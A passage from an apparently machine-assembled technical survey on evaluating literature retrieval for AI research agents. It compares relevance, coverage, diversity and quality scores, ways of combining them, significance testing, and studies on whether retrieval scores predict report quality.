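| owa-glm5 | 754 | 0.821 | 0.243 |
| facets | 613 | 0.841 | 0.333 |
| facetrag | 389 | 0.622 | 0.110 |

Within each topic, longer reports tended to cover more. The average rank correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 for the first batch and 0.72 for the automatic list in the second batch. The researchers conclude that fully automatic evaluation may favour longer reports because it does not penalise wordiness.

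They also warn that length may not be the cause. The four agents with the longest reports all used GPT-5.6 Sol, which may write better reports as well as longer ones. Among these four, the longest reports did not have the highest coverage in either batch, and facets beat owa-glm5 in both with shorter reports. The two batches also covered different topics, so the automatic list may not explain all of the difference between the correlations.

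Human assessors sometimes preferred the report that covered less. In the first batch, they favoured owa-glm5 over sol-research-first on 13 of 17 topics, although owa-glm5's reports on those topics were shorter (805 words on average, compared with 951) and covered less. But the preference was no stronger on topics where the lengths differed more, so brevity may not be the reason. In the second batch, where assessors listed the important facts before comparing the reports, sol-research-first did better, though possibly by chance.

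Coverage was still linked to length under the 1,024-word limit, because the agents wrote very different amounts. Having each agent write on the same topics at 400, 600 and 800 words would separate the effect of length from the effect of the agent.

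## How the scores conflict and how to combine them

Dividing quality by 10 puts all four scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so the invented pipelines can go into a single table:

| Pipeline | Relevance density | Topic coverage | Diversity | Quality | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Narrow | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
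| Broad | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Padded | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The plain average gives Broad and Padded the same score, although Padded is Broad with 20 off-topic papers added. Those papers lower density by 0.25 and raise diversity by 0.25, so the changes cancel out.

Changing the weights creates other problems. Broad scores higher than Padded whenever density has more weight than diversity. But if density gets 40% of the weight and the other three scores get 20% each, Single comes first with 0.61, based on one paper.

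Density also has more influence on the average than quality does, even when the weights are equal, because density ranges from 0.25 to 1.00 here while quality ranges only from 0.60 to 0.80. One common correction is to rescale each score so that the worst pipeline gets 0 and the best gets 1. Single, Broad and Padded would then tie at 0.50, with Narrow at 0.48. Dropping Single from the comparison would raise Narrow to 0.50 as well, even though Narrow's results had not changed.

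The geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product, does separate Broad from Padded because it depends on ratios instead of differences. Padding halves Broad's density but multiplies its diversity by only 1.5, so the product falls by a quarter and the mean falls from 0.60 to 0.56.

However, one zero makes the result zero, as it does for Single. Evaluators can avoid this by replacing very low scores with a small minimum value, but the result depends heavily on that value. Single would get 0.21 with a minimum of 0.01 and 0.38 with a minimum of 0.1. Padding can also still win. If Padded's off-topic papers averaged 9 out of 10 for quality and one of them happened to deal with uncertainty, Padded's geometric mean would be 0.61, slightly above Broad's.

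### Profiles, thresholds and Pareto comparison

The simplest alternative is to report all four scores side by side as a profile, along with the number of papers. A profile shows that Padded's diversity comes with a very low density, which any average would hide. But it doesn't determine which pipeline to choose.

Minimum thresholds can narrow the choice. If someone writing a review wants a topic coverage of at least 0.8 and will accept a density as low as 0.4, only Broad passes. If several pipelines passed, the evaluator could rank them by the score that mattered most for the task. It is best to fix the thresholds before looking at any results, because it is easy to find thresholds that favour a preferred pipeline. Near misses are also worth rechecking, because in a set of 20 papers one wrong label changes the density by 0.05, which could decide whether a pipeline passes.

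Pareto comparison requires no weights or thresholds. One pipeline dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and the evaluator discards every dominated pipeline. In the example, this removes no pipelines, and even Padded stays because it has the highest diversity.

If the evaluator took topic words only from the highly relevant papers, Broad would dominate Padded. Both found the same ten highly relevant papers, so they would tie on quality, coverage and diversity, and Broad has the higher density. Pareto comparison therefore works well only if each score measures something worth having.

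Dominance also becomes less useful as the number of scores grows. If two pipelines had random, unrelated scores, one would beat the other on every score half the time with two scores, but only one time in eight with four.

### Conflicts that come from the formulas

Some of the conflict is purely arithmetical. Suppose a request has t topic words, and a retrieved set covers a share C of them and adds w new ones. InnoEval's diversity is then

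diversity = w / (w + tC)

Diversity can therefore reach 1 only if coverage is 0. A set that covers all eight words of the wildfire request needs eight new words to reach a diversity of 0.50 and 24 to reach 0.75. No set can score 1 on every measure, so even an ideal pipeline would have an average below 1.

Density and coverage have no such link. Twenty highly relevant papers that together mention all eight topic words would score 1.00 on both. They usually conflict because of list length, since later results tend to be less relevant but some add a new topic. A better search method could raise both scores at the same length.

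### InnoEval and SciAtlas

Real search engines show similar conflicts. In Qiao and colleagues' comparison, ScholarEval's results were more relevant but less diverse, AutoSurvey's were more diverse but covered less of the topic, and only InnoEval did well on all three measures.

InnoEval's design may partly explain these results. Writing separate queries for each part of an idea should help coverage, and searching web pages and code as well as papers should bring in other subjects. But the diversity formula may also overstate InnoEval's diversity, since InnoEval adds synonyms to its queries and the formula can count synonyms as new subjects. AutoSurvey is a tool for surveying whole fields, which probably explains why it strays from the topics of a single idea.

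The SciAtlas paper uses the same four scores on a larger scale, with 349 research ideas. GPT-5.5 extracted each idea from a different paper, and experts checked the results. The papers included rejected and unpublished work, so the test wasn't limited to famous ideas. Qiao and colleagues compared SciAtlas with a keyword search, two embedding models, the search component of a literature-synthesis system called OpenScholar, and the agent Claude Code. SciAtlas had the highest result on all four scores. Its quality score was 71.7, compared with 68.5 for the next-best system.

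The tests with parts of SciAtlas switched off suggest how one system could lead on scores that often conflict. The keywords in its graph mainly helped coverage and diversity, the links mainly helped density, and quality depended on both keywords and links.

In both papers, the team's own system wins on scores the team designed, and some features of the second test may have helped. SciAtlas indexes papers by keywords that a program extracted from their titles and abstracts, and both coverage and diversity count topic words, so the index and the scores rely on much the same information. Among the rivals, the keyword search and the embedding models used SciAtlas's own collection of papers, but OpenScholar used a separate one and Claude Code used outside search tools. An independent comparison with one shared collection would be more convincing.

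A conflict can also disappear because of how researchers define the scores. The SciAtlas paper also tests expert search, in which each system names ten authors per idea. SciAtlas had the highest relevance and scored 6.76 out of 10 for diversity, compared with 3.63 for the best rival. But the relevance score counts only the best match among the ten authors, and the grader judges diversity without seeing the idea. A list of one specialist and nine people from unrelated fields could therefore score very well on both.

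### Searching for coverage without losing relevance

Three recent projects tested whether a search method can improve coverage without reducing relevance. All three scored only the top ten results, which removes the effect of list length. They measured relevance with precision and coverage with α-nDCG, which penalizes repetition.

*LANCER* (Ju, Landry and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to rerank search results for coverage. The LLM turns the request into sub-questions, two by default, and rates how well each of the first 100 results answers each sub-question on a scale from 0 to 5. LANCER then sorts the results by the sum of their ratings.

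CoveR changes the search engine itself. In *Search for Coverage*, Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026) took about 80,000 broad queries that people had typed into Bing, each already divided into sub-questions. They had an LLM judge which documents answered which sub-questions, then trained an embedding model to place a query close to documents that answered at least half of its sub-questions and far from documents that answered none.

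Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, combined the two approaches. They started with an embedding model trained for coverage in much the same way as CoveR. GPT-4o then wrote ten sub-questions, a smaller model predicted which documents answered each, and the greedy method chose the documents.

These are some of the results before and after each change, in percent:

| Method | Collection | Requests | Precision | α-nDCG |
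|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANCER on a keyword search | NeuCLIR | 19 | 65.3 → 85.8 | 53.0 → 65.5 |
| LANCER on Qwen3-Embed | NeuCLIR | 19 | 86.8 → 85.3 | 62.7 → 70.7 |
| CoveR | NeuCLIR | 19 | 69.5 → 81.1 | 45.8 → 57.7 |
| CoveR | DUC 2004 | 50 | 62.8 → 68.4 | 51.9 → 57.6 |
| Decompose, Estimate, Select | TREC RAG 2024 | 56 | 75.4 → 77.5 | 62.5 → 70.2 |

Both scores rose in every row except the second, where precision fell by 1.5 points and α-nDCG rose by 8.

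The large gain in the first row is little evidence that aiming for coverage helps, because an ordinary reranker, which used the same LLM to score each document for relevance alone, did even better there, with a precision of 89.5 and an α-nDCG of 67.0. The results from Qwen3-Embed, a strong embedding model, are more informative. There the ordinary reranker reached 86.3 and 63.3, while LANCER's α-nDCG was more than 7 points higher and its precision only one point lower. When the first search is weak, almost any good reranker will improve both scores. Aiming for coverage seems to matter more once most of the results are relevant.

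Better sub-questions would help further. When the researchers gave LANCER the collection's own nugget questions, α-nDCG after the keyword search rose from 65.5 to 76.7 and precision stayed at 85.8.

CoveR's gains are probably smaller than they look. The "before" figures come from the same model after training on ordinary relevance labels, which had made it worse on NeuCLIR. The model that both versions started from scored 74.2 on precision and 49.7 on α-nDCG, so CoveR improved on it by about 7 and 8 points, rather than about 12 on each. A much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embed, beat CoveR on both scores without special training for coverage. CoveR still ranked by relevance about as well as the version trained only on relevance, with an average nDCG of 50.2 compared with 50.1 on 13 standard test collections.

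Simpler ways of adding variety did less well. Ju and colleagues also tried searching with ten generated sub-queries and merging the results. On NeuCLIR, one merging method raised α-nDCG from 45.8 to 50.3 but cut precision from 69.5 to 63.7. The same method lowered both scores on the other two collections. MMR made almost no difference, but they set λ to 0.99, which leaves the ranking nearly unchanged.

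In the third project, Tu and colleagues' final selection step raised α-nDCG from 65.6 to 70.2 but subtopic recall only from 76.2 to 77.0, so most of the α-nDCG gain came from moving documents with new facts closer to the top. The researchers chose the cut-off for "answers the sub-question" using the test requests. With the two stricter cut-offs they tried, α-nDCG was 67.7 and 67.2, so the selection step may add about 2 points instead of nearly 5.

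Selecting documents by their true nugget labels, which no real pipeline has, produced a precision of 80.0 and an α-nDCG of 88.7. The best set for coverage was also more relevant than any set the real pipelines found. At least on this collection, relevance and coverage do not have to conflict, and the main obstacle is predicting what each document contains.

### Deciding whether a difference is real

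Collections with nugget labels are small, so chance can easily produce a gap of a few points between two pipelines. The usual check is a paired test, in which the evaluator runs both pipelines on the same requests and subtracts one score from the other for each request. The standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of requests is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average difference.

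With Qwen3-Embed, LANCER had an average gain of 0.08 across 19 requests. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15 / √19, or 0.034, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.15. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Pairing matters because some requests are hard for every pipeline. If each pipeline's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the evaluator compared the two averages as if they came from unrelated requests, the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.24, so the same gain could easily be due to chance.

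Ju and colleagues found with a paired test that LANCER's gain over Qwen3-Embed alone was significant, but its smaller lead over one of the other rerankers was not. They note that significance is hard to reach on collections of this size. With the same standard deviation of 0.15, an evaluator would need about 200 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03. Tu and colleagues ran no significance tests on their retrieval results and describe the order of the methods as only indicative.

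An even smaller test appears in *SurveyGraph* (2026), which describes a system for writing academic surveys. The test checked whether following links between papers helped a search reach more of the clusters in a graph of the literature. Coverage rose in five of eight runs, fell in one and stayed the same in two. The p-value was 0.156, meaning that a result at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time if the links made no difference. With so few runs, a real improvement is easy to miss. Even seven wins out of eight would give a p-value of 0.07 on a test that counts only wins and losses.

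The SciAtlas comparison covers 349 ideas, which is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain the 3.2-point gap in quality scores. If the scores are out of 100, the gap would be significant unless the differences between the systems had a standard deviation of more than about 30 points. A significance test can't detect a bias that affects every request, though, such as a grader that favours one system.

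Testing several scores also increases the risk of a false positive. With four independent scores and the usual 5% limit, the probability that at least one looks significant by chance is about 19%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by using stricter limits. For four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0125, the next below 0.0167, then 0.025 and 0.05, and the evaluator stops at the first p-value that misses its limit. When Tu and colleagues applied the correction to their comparison of finished answers, two differences with p-values of 0.030 and 0.042 were no longer significant. Evaluators can also avoid the problem by naming one main score in advance.

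A research agent may find different papers each time it runs the same request. Running each request several times and averaging the results reduces this variation. But 40 requests run five times each should still count as 40, because treating them as 200 independent requests would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

### Results by type of request

An average also depends on which requests are in the test. Suppose that a test has 80 requests about forecasting methods and 20 about evacuation, and that two pipelines get these coverage scores:

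| Pipeline | Methods (80 requests) | Evacuation (20 requests) | Average over requests | Average over types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

X wins if every request counts equally, and Y wins if both types do. Someone who mostly asks about evacuation should choose Y.

*Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on NFCorpus, a collection of 3,600 medical documents with 323 queries. The researchers grouped the documents into 326 clusters by subject and compared two embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, on 1,000 random resamples of the queries. OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the resamples when every query counted equally and 63.3% when every cluster did. Neither figure is close to 95%, so the test doesn't establish that either model is better, but it does show that the choice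 of average can change which one appears to be ahead.

The queries were also spread very unevenly across the clusters. More than half had none, and one group of 26 clusters held 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries. In a blog post about their paper *Coverage Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and Garg (2026) report that tumour biology alone accounted for roughly 30% of the queries. The three, who work at Scale AI, became interested in the problem after tuning a customer's search system to a very good score on a test set that turned out not to resemble what the system's users asked.

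Some types of query are harder than others. Klearman and colleagues measured how widely the relevant documents for a query were scattered across clusters and how well the query's subjects matched those of the documents. Average recall in the top 100 results was 0.22 for queries with scattered documents and a poor match, and 0.65 for queries with concentrated documents and a good match. A research agent could therefore seem to improve by 20 points only because someone had replaced hard queries with easy ones.

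Hundreds of clusters are too many for most evaluations, because each would have only a few requests and its average would therefore be very uncertain. Four or five broad types, such as requests within one field, requests that combine two fields and requests on very new subjects, are more practical. The evaluator should choose the types before the test and report the number of requests in each.

### Which score should lead

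The best score depends on what the agent will do with the sources. These are reasonable choices for three common tasks:

| Task | Leading score | Condition to meet first |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | Precision in the top few results | No unreliable source among them |
| Literature review | Subtopic recall | A density that suits the time available for reading |
| Novelty check | Recall of the closest earlier work | A list short enough for someone to check |

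One good paper may be enough to answer a quick question, such as how many hours ahead a neural network can forecast a fire. Single could then be the best of the four pipelines, because its low coverage and diversity would hardly matter. Source quality matters more than usual here, because an agent that reads only one or two sources is unlikely to notice if one of them is wrong. Requiring a minimum quality for each source is therefore safer than averaging quality across sources.

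A literature review needs many different facts, so subtopic recall should come first. Topic coverage is an easier substitute when nobody has written a list of nuggets. A minimum density of 0.4 would rule out Padded and leave Broad as the clear best choice. If the agent will read only part of the list, α-nDCG is better than subtopic recall because it accounts for the order.

A novelty check is different because missing one paper can make the answer wrong, while reading an irrelevant paper takes only a few minutes. Suppose three of the 20 highly relevant papers each describe the wildfire idea in full, and a pipeline finds each one independently with a probability equal to its recall. Broad, with a recall of 0.50, would miss all three and wrongly suggest that the idea was new about 13% of the time (0.5³). Narrow, despite its higher density, has a recall of 0.20 and would make the same mistake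 about 51% of the time (0.8³). If only one such paper existed, Broad would miss it half the time and Narrow 80% of the time.

Nobody knows a pipeline's true recall on the open web, but an evaluator can test it on ideas for which experts have already identified the closest earlier paper, and count how often the pipeline finds that paper. Some of these papers should come from other fields and use different terms, since those are the easiest to miss. Qiao and colleagues ran a related test with 200 cases in the SciAtlas paper. They hid the direct links between a paper, concept or author and its known connections, then asked each system to find those connections by other routes. SciAtlas had an nDCG of 0.51 in the top 20, and the next-best system had 0.18. However, the correct answers came from SciAtlas's own graph, which gave it an advantage that a list chosen by outside experts would remove.

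## Whether retrieval scores predict the quality of the report

An evaluator who scores only the retrieved set assumes that a better set leads to a better report. Some researchers have tested this by measuring how closely retrieval scores correlate with report scores. Others have changed only the search engine or the sources and measured the effect on the answers.

### Coverage scores and finished reports

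In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel and colleagues built 15 retrieval set-ups by combining five search methods with either of two rerankers or none. They connected these to four report-writing pipelines, which all used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and could process up to 50 documents:

- GPT Researcher with one query searches once and writes from the results.
- GPT Researcher with three queries adds two of its own.
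- Bullet List writes ten queries, takes the top five documents for each, extracts the key facts and groups them.
- An iterative pipeline searches, looks for gaps in what it has found and searches again, then drafts and revises.

The requests came from two TREC tasks. One has 19 complex, paragraph-long requests for reports based on news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The other has 55 short questions, such as "why are trade-offs so important to the success of a business?" The iterative pipeline ran only on the complex requests because of its cost.

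Each report's score was its nugget coverage, the share of the nuggets that it included with a citation to a document containing them. The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between this score and several retrieval scores. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. These are the results over all pairs of request and set-up (285 for the complex requests and 825 for the short questions):

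| Requests | Pipeline | α-nDCG | Subtopic recall | Relevance-based nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | One query | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Complex | Three queries | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Complex | Bullet List | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Complex | Iterative | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Short | One query | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Short | Three queries | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Short | Bullet List | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

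On complex requests, the relevance of the documents barely predicted how many nuggets the report would cover. α-nDCG, which gives less credit for repeated nuggets, predicted coverage much better, but even its highest correlation, 0.56 for the one-query pipeline, is moderate. α-nDCG accounts for about 31% (0.56²) of the variation in nugget coverage for that pipeline and only 7% for Bullet List.

Relevance predicted report quality about as well as subtopic recall did on the short questions. Samuel and colleagues suggest that a single very relevant document can often answer a short question, so wide coverage matters less.

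The coverage scores also had an advantage, because they use the same nuggets as the report score. The results support scoring retrieval against the list that will be used to judge the report, but they don't show that coverage of another list, such as the topic words in a request, would predict the report's quality equally well.

Differences between requests may also explain part of the correlations. Suppose one request has three easy nuggets and another has twelve obscure ones. Every set-up will tend to do better on the first request, in both retrieval and writing. This would produce a positive correlation even if no set-up was better than any other. Comparing the set-ups within each request would remove this effect.

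### Averages over a whole benchmark

Someone choosing a search engine wants to know which one works best on average. Samuel and colleagues therefore averaged each set-up's scores over all the requests in a benchmark and correlated the 15 averages:

| Requests | Pipeline | α-nDCG | Subtopic recall | Relevance-based nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | One query | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Complex | Three queries | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
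| Complex | Bullet List | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Complex | Iterative | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Short | One query | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Short | Three queries | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Short | Bullet List | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

When search engines are compared on scores averaged over requests, relevance often predicts report quality as well as coverage does. Coverage is a much better predictor only for Bullet List on complex requests. A search engine that finds relevant documents usually covers the nuggets well too, and averaging reduces the effect of the requests where the two differ. Relevance labels may therefore be enough for choosing between search engines, at least for a simple pipeline.

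With only 15 averages, the correlations are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 0.81 runs from about 0.51 to 0.93, and the interval for 0.29 runs from −0.26 to 0.70.

The correlation of 0.81 also depends on the five weakest of the 15 set-ups, which had an α-nDCG below 0.6. For the other ten, the correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.09. Some drop is normal when the range is narrower, and ten set-ups are very few, but α-nDCG did not help in choosing among the better search engines.

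A single outlier can matter just as much. On short questions, the three-query pipeline had a nugget coverage of 0.263 with one set-up and between 0.51 and 0.62 with all the others. Leaving out that set-up would raise the correlation with α-nDCG from 0.40 to 0.70.

The researchers repeated the test on complex requests with a second automatic evaluator, which gives credit for a nugget even without a citation. For the one-query pipeline, the correlations were 0.68 for α-nDCG and 0.69 for relevance. For the iterative pipeline, they were 0.21 and 0.14.

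In a separate test with videos as sources, better retrieval was associated with lower coverage. Across ten set-ups, α-nDCG correlated at −0.58 with the share of facts that the finished article covered, but at 0.65 with the article's accuracy. Adding a reranker improved α-nDCG for all five search methods and lowered coverage for four of them. The articles were about major events from 2015 to 2023, which were almost certainly in the writing model's training data. The model could therefore cover most of the facts without the videos, and a retrieval score can predict coverage only if the model needs the sources to cover the facts.

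### Why iteration loosens the link

The retrieval scores in this study measure a single search with the original request, but an iterative agent also writes its own queries. If the first results are poor, it can try other words or ask about one part of the subject at a time. A weak search engine may therefore find a document in a later search, which the score doesn't count.

Keyword search without a reranker was the weakest set-up on complex requests. The one-query pipeline covered 45% of the nuggets with this set-up and 61% with its best one. The iterative pipeline covered 49% both with keyword search and with one of the strongest set-ups, which combined three search methods and a reranker.

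This didn't make its reports better overall. Averaged over the 15 set-ups, the iterative pipeline covered 54% of the nuggets, the one-query pipeline 56% and Bullet List 60%.

With a fixed collection of documents, researchers can measure what an agent finds over a whole run. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 hard factual questions with a collection of 100,195 documents. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking which documents supplied the evidence for each answer, about six documents per question.

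When the researchers used the full question as the query, keyword search found 1.2% of the evidence in its top five results, and the embedding model Qwen3-Embed-8B found 14.5%. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries and searched more than 20 times per question, it found 61.7% of the evidence with keyword search and 79.0% with the embedding model. The embedding model's advantage over keyword search fell from about 12 times as much evidence to about 1.3 times as much.

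Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly. They first scored each search method on one ranked list per question, then gave the method to an agent running on GPT-5-mini. The agent searched for exactly three rounds, and GPT-5 graded its answers from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

| Search method | α-nDCG, one list | α-nDCG, three rounds | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
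| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 68.0 | 63.0 | 4.31 |
| DIVER-4B-1020 | 63.7 | 51.6 | 4.16 |
| DIVER-4B | 59.9 | 53.1 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 51.8 | 4.10 |
| GTE-7B | 45.5 | 52.7 | 4.23 |
| Keyword search | 40.3 | 51.5 | 4.12 |

The two α-nDCG columns use different cutoffs and different samples of questions, so only the order of the methods is comparable. Keyword search ranked last of the ten methods tested on a single list, but sixth after three rounds. The single-list ranking and the ranking by answer quality put about a quarter of the pairs of methods in opposite orders (τ = 0.51).

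More searching also narrowed the differences in answer quality. Average quality ranged from 3.50 to 3.95 after one round and from 4.07 to 4.31 after three. When the agent could decide when to stop, quality ranged only from 4.35 to 4.51, but the number of rounds ranged from 5.1 to 7.2. A weak search engine may therefore add time and expense without making the answer much worse, so an evaluator should report the number of searches along with the quality of the answer.

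Iteration can't always make up for poor retrieval. In one run that Zhao and colleagues examined, an agent searched for 13 rounds without finding either of the documents it needed, and then gave a wrong answer. In another, 12 rounds returned 60 results but only 28 different documents, because the rewritten queries kept returning the same ones.

Kim and colleagues found a similar limit when agents searched for papers that could inspire a research project. The first search placed 70% of the useful papers in its top 100, and the agents found almost none of the rest. Two of the agents also dropped roughly half of the useful papers the first search had found. For tasks like this, the first search's score still matters a good deal.

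### The same agent with a better search engine

A correlation can't show what causes what, but changing only the search engine can. Chen and colleagues ran each model once with keyword search and once with the embedding model. These are some of the results, with the figure for keyword search first:

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Evidence found (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 → 70.1 | 61.7 → 79.0 | 23.2 → 21.7 |
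| o3 | 49.3 → 63.5 | 56.6 → 73.2 | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 → 36.1 | 23.0 → 50.8 | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 → 35.4 | 16.4 → 36.9 | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 → 10.4 | 3.1 → 7.8 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

Every model found more evidence and answered more questions correctly with the better search engine, and most needed fewer searches. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it was given all the evidence for each one, so the main difficulty with these questions is finding the evidence.

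*AgentIR* (2026) shows that a search engine designed for agents can add even more. Its search model reads the agent's reasoning as well as its query. On the same questions, an agent from Tongyi answered about 34% correctly with keyword search, 49% with an ordinary embedding model and 66% with AgentIR's model. The number of searches fell from 32.9 with keyword search to 25.9 with AgentIR's model.

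Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. With the embedding model, Claude Opus 4 found 14 percentage points more of the evidence than GPT-4.1 but answered about the same number of questions correctly.

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, show a larger mismatch. They tuned the keyword search for long documents and let agents page through up to 1,000 results per search. With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 58.3% in the original set-up to 74.6%, slightly above the embedding model's 73.0%. They also recorded how much of the evidence the searches returned and how much the agent previewed in excerpts. These are four of the nine models:

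| Model | Evidence returned (%) | Evidence previewed (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7 | 73.6 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 43.3 | 69.8 |

Across all nine models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.00 with the evidence returned and 0.45 with the evidence previewed. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference makes sense because a document at rank 600 doesn't help an agent that never looks that far. For deep searches like these, it is probably better to score the documents the agent previewed than all the documents returned.

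Claude Opus 4.7 did fairly well despite previewing less than half of the evidence. *CORE* (2026) also reports that another search agent's accuracy was well above the share of evidence it found, and explains that an agent needs only enough evidence to answer the question. For example, if a question describes a person by five clues, three may be enough to identify the person. A literature review is meant to cover all the relevant evidence, so missing evidence should harm it more.

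According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), BrowseComp-Plus is the only public benchmark of its kind with document-level relevance labels. These findings about short factual answers therefore all come from one collection.

Correlations across different agents can also reflect how strong their models are. *LifeSearch* (2026) tested 12 systems on everyday research tasks. Systems that took more steps tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.76), as did those that wrote longer reports (0.60). GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and scored 37.1%. A better model may both search for longer and write better, so forcing GLM-5.2 to take 86 steps might not help much.

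### Perfect sources, incomplete reports

Giving a writer ideal sources shows how much of the remaining problem lies outside retrieval. Patel and colleagues did this with DeepScholar-ref, their pipeline for writing related-work sections. They replaced its search results with the important references from the human-written section, and measured how many of that section's nuggets the new text covered:

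| Source of the references | Nugget coverage, GPT-4.1 and Claude | Nugget coverage, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv search | .307 | .241 |
| parallel.ai search | .444 | .265 |
| Important arXiv references | .487 | .316 |
| All important references | .528 | .350 |

With an ordinary arXiv search, the stronger models covered .307 of the nuggets. With the right references, they covered .487 or .528, so about half of the nuggets were still missing. Llama 4 gained less from the same references, and with all of them it covered .350, only slightly more than the stronger models did with the arXiv search.

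The writer accounts for only part of the missing half. The "ideal" set was incomplete because the LLM that chose the important references missed many of them. Some nuggets may also be the human author's own comparisons, which no source contains. But DRBench Pro showed a similar loss between retrieval and report.

Reference coverage can be a poor predictor of nugget coverage. With the stronger models, the pipeline cited 16% of the important references when it used parallel.ai and 15% when it used arXiv search, but nugget coverage was .444 with parallel.ai and .307 with arXiv search. Other sources probably contained many of the same facts as the important references.

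Across the 14 systems in the paper's main comparison, nugget coverage has a correlation of 0.84 with reference coverage and 0.63 with the relevance rate. The correlation with the relevance rate rises to 0.88 without OpenScholar, which had a relevance rate of only 0.017 but average nugget coverage. The systems use different writing models, so both correlations partly reflect which models are better at searching and writing.

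### Irrelevant passages that mislead the writer

Most retrieval scores treat an irrelevant passage as wasted space, but some irrelevant passages do active harm. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured the harm by giving a model a question and one passage without the answer. The model was supposed to decline to answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

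distracting effect = 1 − probability of declining

The researchers then put a passage with the answer next to a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). These are the shares of correct answers for three of the seven models:

| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
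| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |

Hard distractors lower the models' scores by 6 to 11 percentage points. In one example, the question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage, which an LLM had written for the test, described it as a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

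Better search engines also returned irrelevant passages that were more distracting. Those near the top of the list were the most distracting, and after reranking, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more so. An irrelevant passage that a reranker ranks highly is evidently more likely to mislead the writer.

This suggests that Padded's 20 off-topic papers may harm the report less than we'd expect from their number. An earlier study that Amiraz and colleagues cite found that random passages didn't lower the quality of answers, while related passages that lacked the answer did. Twenty papers on forecasting floods could mislead a writer more than Padded's papers on medicine and economics, but relevance density would be 0.25 in both cases.

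Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, turned this idea into a score called UDCG. A relevant passage counts as useful to the extent that the model is willing to answer from it alone. If P is the total usefulness of the relevant passages, N is the total distracting effect of the others and k is the number of passages, then

UDCG = σ((P − N/3) / k)

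where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Take one relevant passage with a usefulness of 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. If each of the four has a distracting effect of 0.1, UDCG is 0.54. If each has an effect of 0.9, it is 0.49. Precision is 0.20 in both cases.

The researchers tested six models on five sets of questions. For each question, they made ten sets of five passages and ranked the sets by a retrieval score. They compared this ranking with one based on the model's answers, with correct answers first, refusals second and wrong answers last. The average rank correlation was 0.54 for nDCG, 0.58 for precision and 0.64 for UDCG. Precision correlated more strongly than nDCG for every model on every set of questions, so the order of five passages seems to matter little to a model that reads them all.

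These correlations are probably higher than they would be in practice. Half of the sets had no relevant passage, and answers from those sets never counted as correct, so any score that could detect a relevant passage would correlate with correctness for that reason alone. The test also covered only questions with short answers. UDCG requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

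### A score without the total number of relevant documents

Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, propose a measure, T, that doesn't need the total number of relevant documents, unlike recall and F1. If a set of K documents contains p relevant ones, then

T = (1 − α) × p − α × (K − p) / K

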